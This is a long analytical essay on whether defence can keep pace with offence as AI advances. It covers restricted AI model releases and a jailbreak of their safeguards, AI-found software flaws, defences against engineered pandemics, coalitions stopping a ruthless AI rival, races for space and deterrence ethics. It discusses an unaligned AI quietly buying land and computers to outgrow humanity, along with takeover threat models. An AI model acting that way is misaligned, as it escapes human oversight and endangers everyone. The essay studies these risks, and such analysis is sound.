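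Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products, released in June, that use the same underlying model. Fable was available to everyone, but it passed requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards and went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The November versions keep the split, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

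Someone found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak) almost immediately, and the US government responded with export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so Anthropic also needs to notice and ban people who keep trying.

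Defenders have found far more flaws than they have fixed. The table combines figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) with the May count of fixes from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

| Anthropic's public figures | May 2026 | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
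| Known fixes | 97 | 202 | 217 |

The comparison makes the defenders look worse than they are. Most findings are what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked. The public record also lags behind events. The security company VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic lists as fixed.

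Even so, the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is large among those that people have checked. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports 5,276 validated flaws on the public list, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic lists only 4% of these as fixed.

Possible security flaws are being found faster than people can review them. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 in six months and had manually reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years, even if it found no more. It now offers a scanner that lets the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, check findings themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were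 minor.

Fixing flaws is faster when one organisation controls the code. Anthropic fixed 18,000 issues in its own systems during its training delay. These were probably not all as serious as the flaws in the public list, but nobody outside the company had to approve the changes.

Defenders can also leave attackers less to search. Claude found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that had silently stopped working, according to Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026). The work led to fixes in OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. The security researcher Halvar Flake called reducing the exposed parts of a system "the one thing that reliably works", as quoted in Constantin's *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (2026). In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, reducing the exposed parts amounts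 to reducing the total number of flaws, so defenders can find them all with less effort.

A fix doesn't protect people until they install it. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. But Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. On these figures, attackers could have the full details for about 45 days before a typical user installs the fix.

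On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites while they dealt with the danger. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass attacks. Defenders seem to have acted in time, but they had to restrict services that people use every day.

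The feared wave of attacks has not appeared in VulnCheck's figures either. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that defence is winning, because criminals exploit only a small fraction of known flaws in any year, and the most serious attackers try to avoid detection.

Restricting the strongest models works only until others can match them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that such models were about three months behind the leaders on average, and the best are still some months behind. A lag of six to twelve months would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, so the date could be earlier or later. But at the October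 rate of review, reviewers would still be working through Anthropic's backlog in September 2028. The head start therefore helps mainly in protecting the most important systems, unless AI also speeds up checking and repair.

### Defence against engineered disease

Biology is probably harder to defend than software. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates it "strongly offense dominant", though it calls its ratings speculative. As The Course Correct notes, Amodei has also described "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology", though he allows that new technology could change this. The main reason is that a contagious disease copies itself, so infecting more people takes the attacker no extra work, while the defender has to protect each person.

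Defence can therefore be affordable even when it costs far more than the attack. Suppose an attack cost $10 million and protection cost $100 for each of eight billion people. The protection would cost $800 billion, which is 80,000 times as much as the attack but less than 1% of the world's annual output. If it worked against every airborne disease, a rival could spend a hundred times as much on attacks without forcing the coalition to increase its own spending by the same factor. Garfinkel and Dafoe's question about covering every route therefore matters more here than the cost ratio. Pathogens can enter the body in only a few ways, however many kinds there are.

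Filters and ultraviolet light can remove germs from the air without anyone knowing which disease is spreading. Eadie and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, reduced live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. Results in ordinary buildings are weaker. A randomised trial of a different kind of ultraviolet light in four Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no significant effect on its main measure of infections, although a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer infections. The benefit may have been limited because residents also infected one another at close range or in rooms without the lamps.

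Cheaper devices also work. A box fan with four or five ordinary furnace filters taped to it costs about $100 and can clean a classroom's air roughly four times an hour.

Protective equipment can keep essential workers at their jobs. A reusable rubber respirator costs around $30, so giving one to each of 50 million workers would cost about $1.5 billion. The best filters stop at least 99.97% of test particles, but the respirators are uncomfortable, they leak if they fit badly, and people have to take them off to eat. They also have to be stockpiled before the outbreak. In March 2020, American officials said that the national stockpile had about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a severe year-long pandemic.

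Several fairly weak measures can stop an outbreak if people combine them. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and air cleaning and masks each halve the spread, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. If each person would normally infect ten others, the same measures lower the average only to 2.5 and the outbreak keeps growing, so they might not stop a disease designed to spread unusually well.

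Early detection gives people time to put these measures in place. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage, which lets them find a disease that nobody was looking for. If an outbreak doubles every three days, detecting it when one person in 1,000 has caught the disease, instead of one in 100, gains about ten days. Early detection matters most for a disease that spreads for a long time before anyone feels ill. The coalition cannot count on a warning from its spies, since Western governments missed the scale of the Soviet programme for over a decade.

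Vaccines are slower. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley and colleagues, 2024) estimates that meeting this target would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths.

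Even 100 days would be too long without other defences. An outbreak that doubled every three days could in theory go from one person to the whole world in that time. If air cleaning, masks and distancing lengthened the doubling time to ten days, only about 1,000 people would have caught it. Distributing vaccines takes longer still. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If a coalition protected only its richest members, the disease could keep spreading and mutating in the others.

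These defences cost far less than a pandemic. In 2021, the White House proposed a $65 billion plan for better vaccines, tests, protective equipment and early warning, spread over seven to ten years. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, about 250 times as much. Congress did not fund most of the plan. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines.

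## Is defence enough, or must a ruthless power be stopped from growing?

A majority can also stop a ruthless minority. In Christiano's example, the people who hold 99% of all resources could agree to shut down the unaligned AI that holds the other 1%. They would then do better than if they copied its strategy, and they would not need shelters or air filters. But they would first have to notice the AI, agree that it is dangerous, and find someone willing to act.

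### Who pays for stopping a rival

Stopping a rival takes the fewest resources early on. Suppose it takes twice the resources the rival holds. Stopping a rival with 1% of the total would then take about 2% of the coalition's resources. If the rival first grows 5% a year faster than the coalition for 50 years, stopping it would take about 23%. But the evidence against the rival is weakest at the start, because an AI that is quietly buying land and computers looks much like any other successful investor.

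Even if the members of a majority agree about the danger, each may leave it to the others to stop the rival. Suppose the coalition has 99 members with 1 unit of resources each. The rival will eventually destroy a tenth of what everyone owns, and stopping it would take 2 units. The coalition would save 9.9 units by spending 2, but no member will spend 2 to save its own 0.1. If they share the burden equally, each contributes about 0.02, but each would still rather let the other 98 contribute.

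One very large member can solve this problem. A member with 30 of the 99 units would save 3 by contributing 2, so it has a reason to act alone, much as Britain paid for most of the naval campaign against the slave trade. Members can also promise to contribute only if enough others do, or refuse to trade with those who don't. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, American and Chinese superintelligent AIs design a third AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. This enforcer would not be tempted to leave the work to others, but both sides would need to be sure that it really had this purpose.

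New rivals can also appear inside the coalition, where a majority that watches only its known enemies would miss them. In the comments on his essay, Christiano was especially worried that people would hand what they own to an unaligned AI because it looked promising at first, when they could have stayed out of the competition.

### Rivals that will not bargain

Two ordinary rivals racing to settle the universe would both prefer to waste less, so both have a reason to sign a treaty, as in an arms race. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements, partly because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

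He is more worried about locusts, which want only to grow and consume and have no further use for what they take. A paperclip maximiser would agree not to burn a galaxy for a slightly faster trip to the next one, because it could have turned that galaxy into paperclips, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn the galaxy. An arms race with locusts would be just as hard to end, because they like building weapons. Restraint by the coalition would achieve nothing, because nothing the coalition does will persuade a locust to show restraint in return.

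Carlsmith admits that singling out the one value system that favors what everyone else hopes to avoid is a little unfair. Nobody has to build an AI with those values, but he thinks competition pushes in this direction, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it only as a means. A member of his audience pointed out that the first real cases would probably be half-locusts, which also care about something besides growth. That could help the coalition, because such a rival may slow down if the coalition offers it enough of the other thing it cares about.

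A universe full of locusts might not be worthless either. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit one another, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether that kind of intelligence brings consciousness. He later regretted the name "locusts" because it suggests pests. He still considers it plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad, and does not want to test this.

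### Burning one galaxy to win another

Wei Dai has proposed a small model of a race for space. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns as fuel, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to how much they burned. If the coalition burns *a* and its rival burns *b*, the coalition ends with

0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The first two terms are what it has left at home, and the last is its share of the new galaxy. Burning a little more is worthwhile until the extra territory is worth only as much as the extra fuel. Setting the derivative to zero finds that point, which gives *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. If both players reason this way, each burns 0.25, gets half of the new galaxy, and finishes with 0.75. If they had agreed to burn almost nothing, each would have finished with nearly 1.

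Dai considered only two players who both want to have something left. The same formula also applies if the rival is a locust and burns its entire half. The coalition's best reply is then to burn about 0.21, the value of *a* that solves 0.5/(*a* + 0.5)² = 1.

| | Both want resources | Rival burns everything |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition burns | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rival burns | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Coalition's share of the new galaxy | 50% | 29% |
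| Coalition's final holdings | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Rival's final holdings | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Total burned | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The locust gets 71% of the new galaxy and is now the larger power, although it has slightly less than if it had burned only a quarter. The coalition could keep up by burning its own half too. Each side would then finish with 0.5, so the coalition would keep an equal share of influence but have less to use it on.

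The effect builds up if the race continues. Suppose the locust burns everything it has to compete for a third galaxy, then a fourth and a fifth, and the coalition makes its best reply each time without looking further ahead. After the fifth, the locust holds about 0.96 of a galaxy and the coalition about 0.62. The coalition hasn't become poorer since the second galaxy, but its holdings have stayed fairly constant while the two sides burned more than two thirds of the five galaxies.

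A large majority is less exposed, though not as safe as its size suggests. If the coalition starts with 0.99 and the rival burns its whole 0.01, the coalition does best by burning 0.09, which leaves it with 1.80 but lets the rival take 10% of the new galaxy. Burning 0.5 would hold the rival to about 2% but leave the coalition with 1.47. Any small rival that wants resources, locust or not, would burn everything at this stage, because the new galaxy is so large compared with what it owns.

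### How much speed the fuel buys

These results depend on the assumption that burning twice the fuel wins twice the territory. Ryan Greenblatt doubts this because he thinks a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources could launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum possible speed, so burning more would achieve little.

The physics of high speeds gives him some support. No probe can reach the speed of light, and each step closer takes much more energy. A probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram as one travelling at 99%. On a journey to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the faster probe would arrive about 23,000 years earlier, a saving of less than 1%. If the coalition also has enough energy for the faster probe, both sides' probes would arrive at the same time.

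Dai replied that a player could use the extra fuel to send more colony ships, with warships to escort them, instead of to go faster. He also suggested that probes may only be able to travel a limited distance before stopping, perhaps ten times the gap between neighbouring galaxies. Every new colony would then face its own race for the next targets. Another participant objected that the frontier would have moved on by the time a colony had turned matter into fuel. Greenblatt was not confident of his estimate, and nobody settled the matter.

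The same figures can be used to estimate how much a coalition loses by thinking before it expands. If its rival sends a probe to Andromeda at 99% of light speed, the coalition can launch 1,000 years later and still arrive at the same time by using about 2% more energy per kilogram. It cannot catch up if the rival is already travelling as fast as anyone can, or if the destination is nearby. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away, so a rival with a 1,000-year start could settle thousands of nearby stars before the coalition launched anything.

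*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* raises a related worry about friendly AI systems that answer to companies, police forces or governments. Those in charge may not want to colonise space, or may lack the authority to, while a hostile AI has no such limits. The coalition might therefore need to claim territory before deciding how to use it, which flexible influence was supposed to allow.

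### A war between galaxies

Whether the coalition could hold its territory depends on how well a galaxy can defend itself. The AI researcher Beren Millidge examined this in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the answer might matter even for decisions in the relatively near future. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which the two sides are about equally strong, each can use nearly all the energy of its galaxy, and there is no physics beyond what people know today. He considers three weapons.

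Giant lasers are the most efficient of these. Their beams lose almost no energy on the way, and they arrive without warning because nothing travels faster than light. On Millidge's figure for a whole galaxy's power, a concentrated beam could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. But the attackers have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, whereas a space habitat that changed its speed by just one metre per second could end up about a thousand times the Earth–Sun distance from where the attackers expected it.

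Projectiles travelling at nearly the speed of light can correct their aim as they approach, so they can hit moving habitats. But light travels faster, so defenders can see a launch before the projectile arrives. If one left Andromeda at 90% of light speed and the defenders saw the launch, they would have nearly 280,000 years to prepare. They could deflect it without destroying it, by using a laser to boil off part of its surface and push it sideways. A push of one metre per second a year before impact would make it miss by more than twice the width of the Earth. The projectile could steer back, but only until it ran out of fuel. Late detection is much more dangerous, because defenders who first saw the projectile one light-hour away would have less than seven minutes.

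Invasion ships have the hardest task. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge, who explains that, unlike projectiles, they have to slow down at their destination. They must carry fuel to brake, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. Their engines would point at the defenders while they braked, perhaps for thousands of years. Any ships that survived would have to build an industry from nothing where the defenders had been established for millions of years.

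Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more resources than a well-prepared defender. A paperclip maximiser that had filled one galaxy would probably leave the next one alone, because it would lose more paperclips in a war than it could gain. He allows two exceptions: a young civilization that has not prepared its defences, and an attacker that does not mind using up the resources. Carlsmith's locusts could be attackers of the second kind.

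The anonymous physics review *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* finds that Millidge's conclusion may be right but several steps in his argument fail. For example, he suggests hiding important equipment behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would bend laser light around it and focus the light on the other side. Another critic complained that Millidge's civilizations still fight with ships, lasers and bullets, as if nobody had invented anything important since the 2020s. Millidge also leaves out spying, hacking and alliances.

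Defence has a hidden drawback in his account, because civilizations have to spread out to be safe. Dense clusters of computers around a star would think faster and waste less energy, but they are easy targets. This could put a coalition at a disadvantage if its rival knew that it would never attack, even in retaliation. The rival could then build dense clusters, while the coalition would still have to spread out.

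Millidge's case for strong defence applies between galaxies, which is its biggest limitation for a contest between humans and a ruthless AI. He expects attack and defence to be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, where an attacker's information about its target would be only years or centuries old, and he considers humanity extremely vulnerable while it lives on planets. A coalition and its rival would begin on the same planet. Strong defences between galaxies would protect whoever survived that early stage, and would make the territory they seized during it very hard to take back.

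### Combining the estimates

People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that war in space favours defenders, and their certainty surprises him. A commenter on his talk put the chance that it does at about 80%. The commenter argued that whoever reaches resources first can protect them by using a small fraction of them, because everything in space is far away and getting there quickly takes a lot of resources. On this view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter agreed that the coalition would need serious countermeasures if defence turned out to be weak, or for as long as nobody knew whether it was.

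The 20% covers territory that locusts could conquer, not territory that nobody owns yet. Strong defences make the race for unclaimed territory more important because the winner keeps what it takes. If locusts reached half of all unclaimed galaxies first, the coalition would lose that half even with perfect defences.

The commenter also left out vacuum decay, reasoning that it would gain nobody any resources, and thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could trigger it. If the two estimates are independent, there is a 48% chance that defence works and nobody can trigger vacuum decay. Both estimates are informal guesses, and the one for vacuum decay relies on what the commenter had heard from better-informed people.

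### Dangers that spread faster than any warning

Vacuum decay would leave almost no time to react, and no known shield would stop it, so the only defence is to prevent anyone from starting it. The commenter listed other possible chain reactions, such as setting off supernovas or collapsing objects into black holes.

*Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* argues that such dangers make settling more stars a risk rather than a protection. A civilization on several planets can survive an asteroid that hits one of them. But if anyone anywhere can destroy everything, each new settlement is another place where that could happen. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers 100 billion settled star systems. If each had a one in a trillion chance per century of causing a galaxy-wide disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 10% per century and about 63% over a thousand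 years.

The essay proposes limiting how much any one civilization may own, on the theory that starting vacuum decay would take at least a star's worth of energy. An enforcer with far more than the limit would stop anyone who exceeded it. If several civilizations could secretly combine their resources, the enforcer would also have to monitor their communications. The civilizations could instead enforce the limit together, but with billions of them, some would probably reject it.

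The essay's author puts the chance that such threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20% to 70%, depending on the day. The danger would be much smaller if advanced civilizations came to share enough values to leave the universe alone, or if the first settlers sent the same trustworthy AI to every star, but a locust-like rival would undermine both possibilities.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

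The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) made the earlier case for prevention on Earth. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist who discovers this cannot keep it quiet for long. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. Governments could try to confiscate all the glass or all the batteries, but some would remain, and people would keep blowing up cities.

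Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems when countries think their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

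General protection against black balls would require worldwide surveillance in real time, and sometimes the system would have to be in place before the dangerous technology was invented. Partial protection would not be enough. If one person in ten million would use a nuclear bomb that was easy to make, a world of eight billion would have 800 such people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. If the system also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million, or 10,000 for every real attacker.

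Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. Governments would then monitor thousands of orders instead of billions of people, and nobody would have to judge the customers' values. This approach works only for technologies that depend on something scarce. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is partly why only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

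Police powers would not be enough against a ruthless state or a powerful AI, because no police force could arrest either one. This problem falls under Bostrom's second gap, the lack of a way to make powerful actors follow global rules.

### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, try to fill this gap without a world government. They argue that no great power would let another gain overwhelming AI on its own. If one tried, its rivals could sabotage the project with anything from cyberattacks on its training runs to physical attacks on its data centres. Each side would expect this and hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

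This kind of threat suits a constrained coalition better than most because it targets computers instead of cities. It also reduces free-riding, since any country that fears being left behind has its own reason to act.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project can become dangerous so gradually that outsiders may not notice. Rivals may also miss some projects. If a country runs three secret projects and its rivals have a 70% chance of discovering each one, they have only a 34% chance of discovering all three. A government that expected sabotage could hide its computers, spread them out or bury them.

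Sabotage also only delays a project temporarily. If each attack sets it back two months, the saboteurs have to succeed every two months to keep it from advancing. Bombing a data centre would delay it for longer, but a nuclear power might treat that as an act of war. The target may therefore doubt that anyone would accept the consequences of carrying out a threat to bomb, a problem Sechser and Fuhrmann also found with nuclear blackmail.

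A ruthless state can use sabotage too. It could wreck the coalition's careful projects while protecting its own, and would worry less about collateral damage. Deterrence by sabotage might slow everyone down, giving time for safety research and treaties, but it does not particularly favour the side with better values.

### When the enforcer becomes the danger

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least on locust-like values. The methods he lists include forbidding people to create beings with such values and limiting space settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power. He finds this frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

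People who support a strong enforcer usually imagine the version they prefer, but they may get a different one. Carlsmith's worst case is a totalitarian government, but he also worries about an incompetent one, or one that protects itself from newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. If a world prevented all dangerous change, its people might also stop learning and never discover that some of their values were mistaken.

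Control may not even work, because the enforcer would have to foresee threats from outside and from its own members, and keep its values stable for a very long time without freezing them. An audience member asked what would happen if a civilization that had limited its own growth met aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepted that such a civilization would lose to them or be dragged into an arms race, though he suspects life is so rare that there may be no one to meet.

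The commenter's 20% can serve as a rough limit on how much danger from the enforcer is acceptable. Suppose free competition carries a 20% chance that everything of value is lost, and an enforcer would remove this risk but might itself become an equally bad tyranny. Creating the enforcer makes sense only if the chance of tyranny is below 20%. If the enforcer would remove only half the risk from competition, the limit is about 11%. A tyranny on Earth might last for decades, but one that controlled every weapon and spaceship might never end, so it is reasonable to count it as a total loss.

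A coalition can lower the chance of tyranny by giving its enforcer less to do. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes a suggestion by Jacob Watts for a monitoring system built into every settlement. The system would check only for preparations for a galaxy-wide disaster and instantly delete all other data. It would have little power and would alert others if it detected a threat. Such a system would be hard to turn into a dictator, but the coalition's members would again have to decide who would bear the burden of acting on a warning.

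## May the coalition break its own rule when it is about to lose?

If defence and enforcement both fail, a coalition facing defeat could still try to save itself by breaking the rule it has sworn to keep. Philosophers have argued about this choice mostly in the case of the ban on deliberately killing civilians in war.

### Absolute rules and thresholds

In 1956, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, however many lives it saves. But Anscombe was not a pacifist. She accepted the doctrine of double effect, under which soldiers may attack an army knowing that some civilians will die, if they do not aim at the civilians and the deaths are not out of proportion to what the attack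 achieves. She also blamed the apparent need for the bombs on the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender.

Consequentialists value the rule only for its results. They would kill 10,000 civilians to save 11,000 if there were no better way and the killing had no other bad effects. Frightened leaders are poor judges of both conditions, so a consequentialist may still tell them to treat the rule as nearly unbreakable. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, objects that this protection is too weak, because civilians are safe only while sparing them produces the best results. The objection is stronger when the far future is at stake. If the future could contain a million billion lives, raising the chance of saving it by one in a billion would be worth a million lives, so a leader could justify a massacre by guessing at a tiny increase that nobody could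 check.

Threshold deontologists think the rule binds until obeying it would lead to catastrophe. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, mentions Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel and Richard Brandt as acknowledging that such exceptions may be necessary. But it is hard to decide where to put the threshold. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save at least 1,000. If 999 people are in danger, the killing is forbidden until one more person wanders into danger, so anyone who wanted to save the 999 would have a reason to lure someone else in. A vaguer threshold avoids this absurdity but gives leaders less guidance.

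### Walzer's supreme emergency

The best-known threshold view comes from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. He allows an exception in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) explains Walzer's two conditions. The danger must be so close that no other way of fighting is left, and it must be something unusual and horrifying, such as the massacre of a people, rather than ordinary defeat.

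Walzer's main case is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks the exception began in 1940, when Britain seemed alone against Germany and had few other means of attacking it. According to Bellamy, it ended in 1942, after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Germany had suffered its first reversals. Primoratz places the crisis in early 1942, which fits the argument badly because both countries were already fighting Germany.

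By Walzer's dates, most of the bombing came too late to be justified. The Royal Air Force (RAF) was not ordered to make civilian morale its main target until February 1942, and most of the German civilians who died in air raids died after that year, including tens of thousands in Hamburg in 1943 and about 25,000 in Dresden in 1945. Earlier raids were too inaccurate to achieve much. A 1941 government study found that among crews who reported hitting their targets, only about one in three had come within five miles. Walzer accepted that leaders cannot know whether bombing civilians will work, and said they have to wager that crime against an immeasurable evil.

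Bellamy denies that Britain had to choose between bombing cities and losing. Senior RAF commanders had favoured attacks on cities since 1918, so this was the plan they had ready in 1940. One officer, John Slessor, had argued in the early 1930s for attacking supply lines and supporting troops instead, and American aircraft attacked supply lines with great effect before D-Day in 1944. Slessor's methods would have been less useful in 1940, because Britain no longer had an army in France to support, and crews who missed cities would also have missed railway bridges. But Bellamy is right that if armed forces prepare only forbidden methods, they will have no others in an emergency.

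Walzer describes the killing in such an emergency as a case of "dirty hands", in which a leader ought to do something that is still wrong. He therefore approved of the British leaders' refusal to honour Arthur Harris, who had commanded the bombers. The refusal seems unfair to Harris, because his superiors had approved the policy. *Return from the Wilderness*, an article on the RAF's website, calls him a scapegoat for people with greater responsibility.

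The philosopher Brian Orend argues that deliberately killing civilians in such cases is wrong but excusable, as when a terrified man grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz answers that governments usually discuss such campaigns in committees, with time to think, and would exclude a minister who panicked. He considers deliberately killing civilians "almost absolutely wrong" and proposes a narrower exception than Walzer's, for cases in which a whole people faces extermination or expulsion from its land.

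### Kavka's paradox of deterrence

A frightening enough threat might prevent the emergency. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and that cannot bluff because its enemy would probably find out. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people without doing enough good to justify it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. A sincere threat to retaliate would cut the chance to 1%, but retaliating would kill another 10 million. The threat lowers the expected number of deaths from 5 million to 200,000, which is a strong reason to make it. But once the attack has happened, retaliating would add 10 million deaths and prevent none.

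Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. But rational and good people cannot form such an intention while knowing that they would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. They may therefore have a duty to corrupt themselves, for instance through a re-education programme that makes them vengeful. They could also hand the decision to someone who is already vengeful, or to a machine.

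Many moralists reject Kavka's conclusion because they think intending a wrong is itself wrong. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence, though he rejects it. Kavka answers that a deterrent intention is unusual because people form it so that they will never have to act on it, and because it works by changing what others do.

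The practical risks are harder to dismiss. A government has to train crews and write orders to make its intention real, and someone may carry out those orders by mistake. In the example, the threat saves 4.8 million lives on average. If a false alarm would start a war that killed 20 million, a 24% chance of a false alarm would cancel the benefit.

### Gauthier's reply and his change of mind

In 1984, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) describes this as a challenge to the usual idea that a rational person always maximises expected benefit. On Gauthier's view, someone who adopts the best available policy is still rational in following it when it turns out badly.

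David Lewis disagreed in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He said that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so one can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. This seems right, though it does not help leaders who have to become the kind of people who would do both.

Gauthier later withdrew much of his argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares a promise between farmers with a threat. If I promise to help with your harvest in return for your help with mine, I am better off keeping the promise than if we had each worked alone. But suppose I threaten to stop maintaining a lane we share unless you do your part. If you refuse and I carry out the threat, I am worse off than if I had never made it. So it is rational to keep the promise, but normally not to carry out a single failed threat.

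A general policy of making threats can still be rational if the gains from successful threats exceed the losses from failed ones. Nine successes that each gain 5 would outweigh one failure that loses 20. But no gains could outweigh the loss of everything, so Gauthier concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat. His conclusion offers a coalition little protection, because a rival can leave the decision to a machine or be less rational than Gauthier's agents.

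Lewis thought the paradox had little to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a commander would not know how much of the country had survived or how many weapons the enemy had left. Retaliation might save lives by destroying those weapons. Lewis argued that a country with a large arsenal needs to intend only the retaliation that would be right in those circumstances, because the prospect of it is frightening enough to deter an attack.

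### Whom the coalition may threaten

A coalition might want to deter a rival from releasing a plague by threatening to release one in return. Most victims of the retaliation would be people the rival rules, who may have had no say in the attack. Lewis objected to massive nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union for the same reason, describing Soviet subjects as victims of their own government.

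Retaliation in kind may also be a poor deterrent. A dictator who cares little about his subjects loses little when they die, and a machine cannot catch a disease. Both would lose more if the coalition destroyed their weapons, computers or power stations, so threatening to do that is more effective as well as more acceptable.

Farrell argues in *Justification of Deterrent Violence* that at least some deterrent violence is justifiable on the same grounds as self-defence. If someone's wrongdoing forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed, it is fairer that the wrongdoer suffer. This argument covers the leaders who order an attack and the forces that carry it out, but not a child in the attacker's capital.

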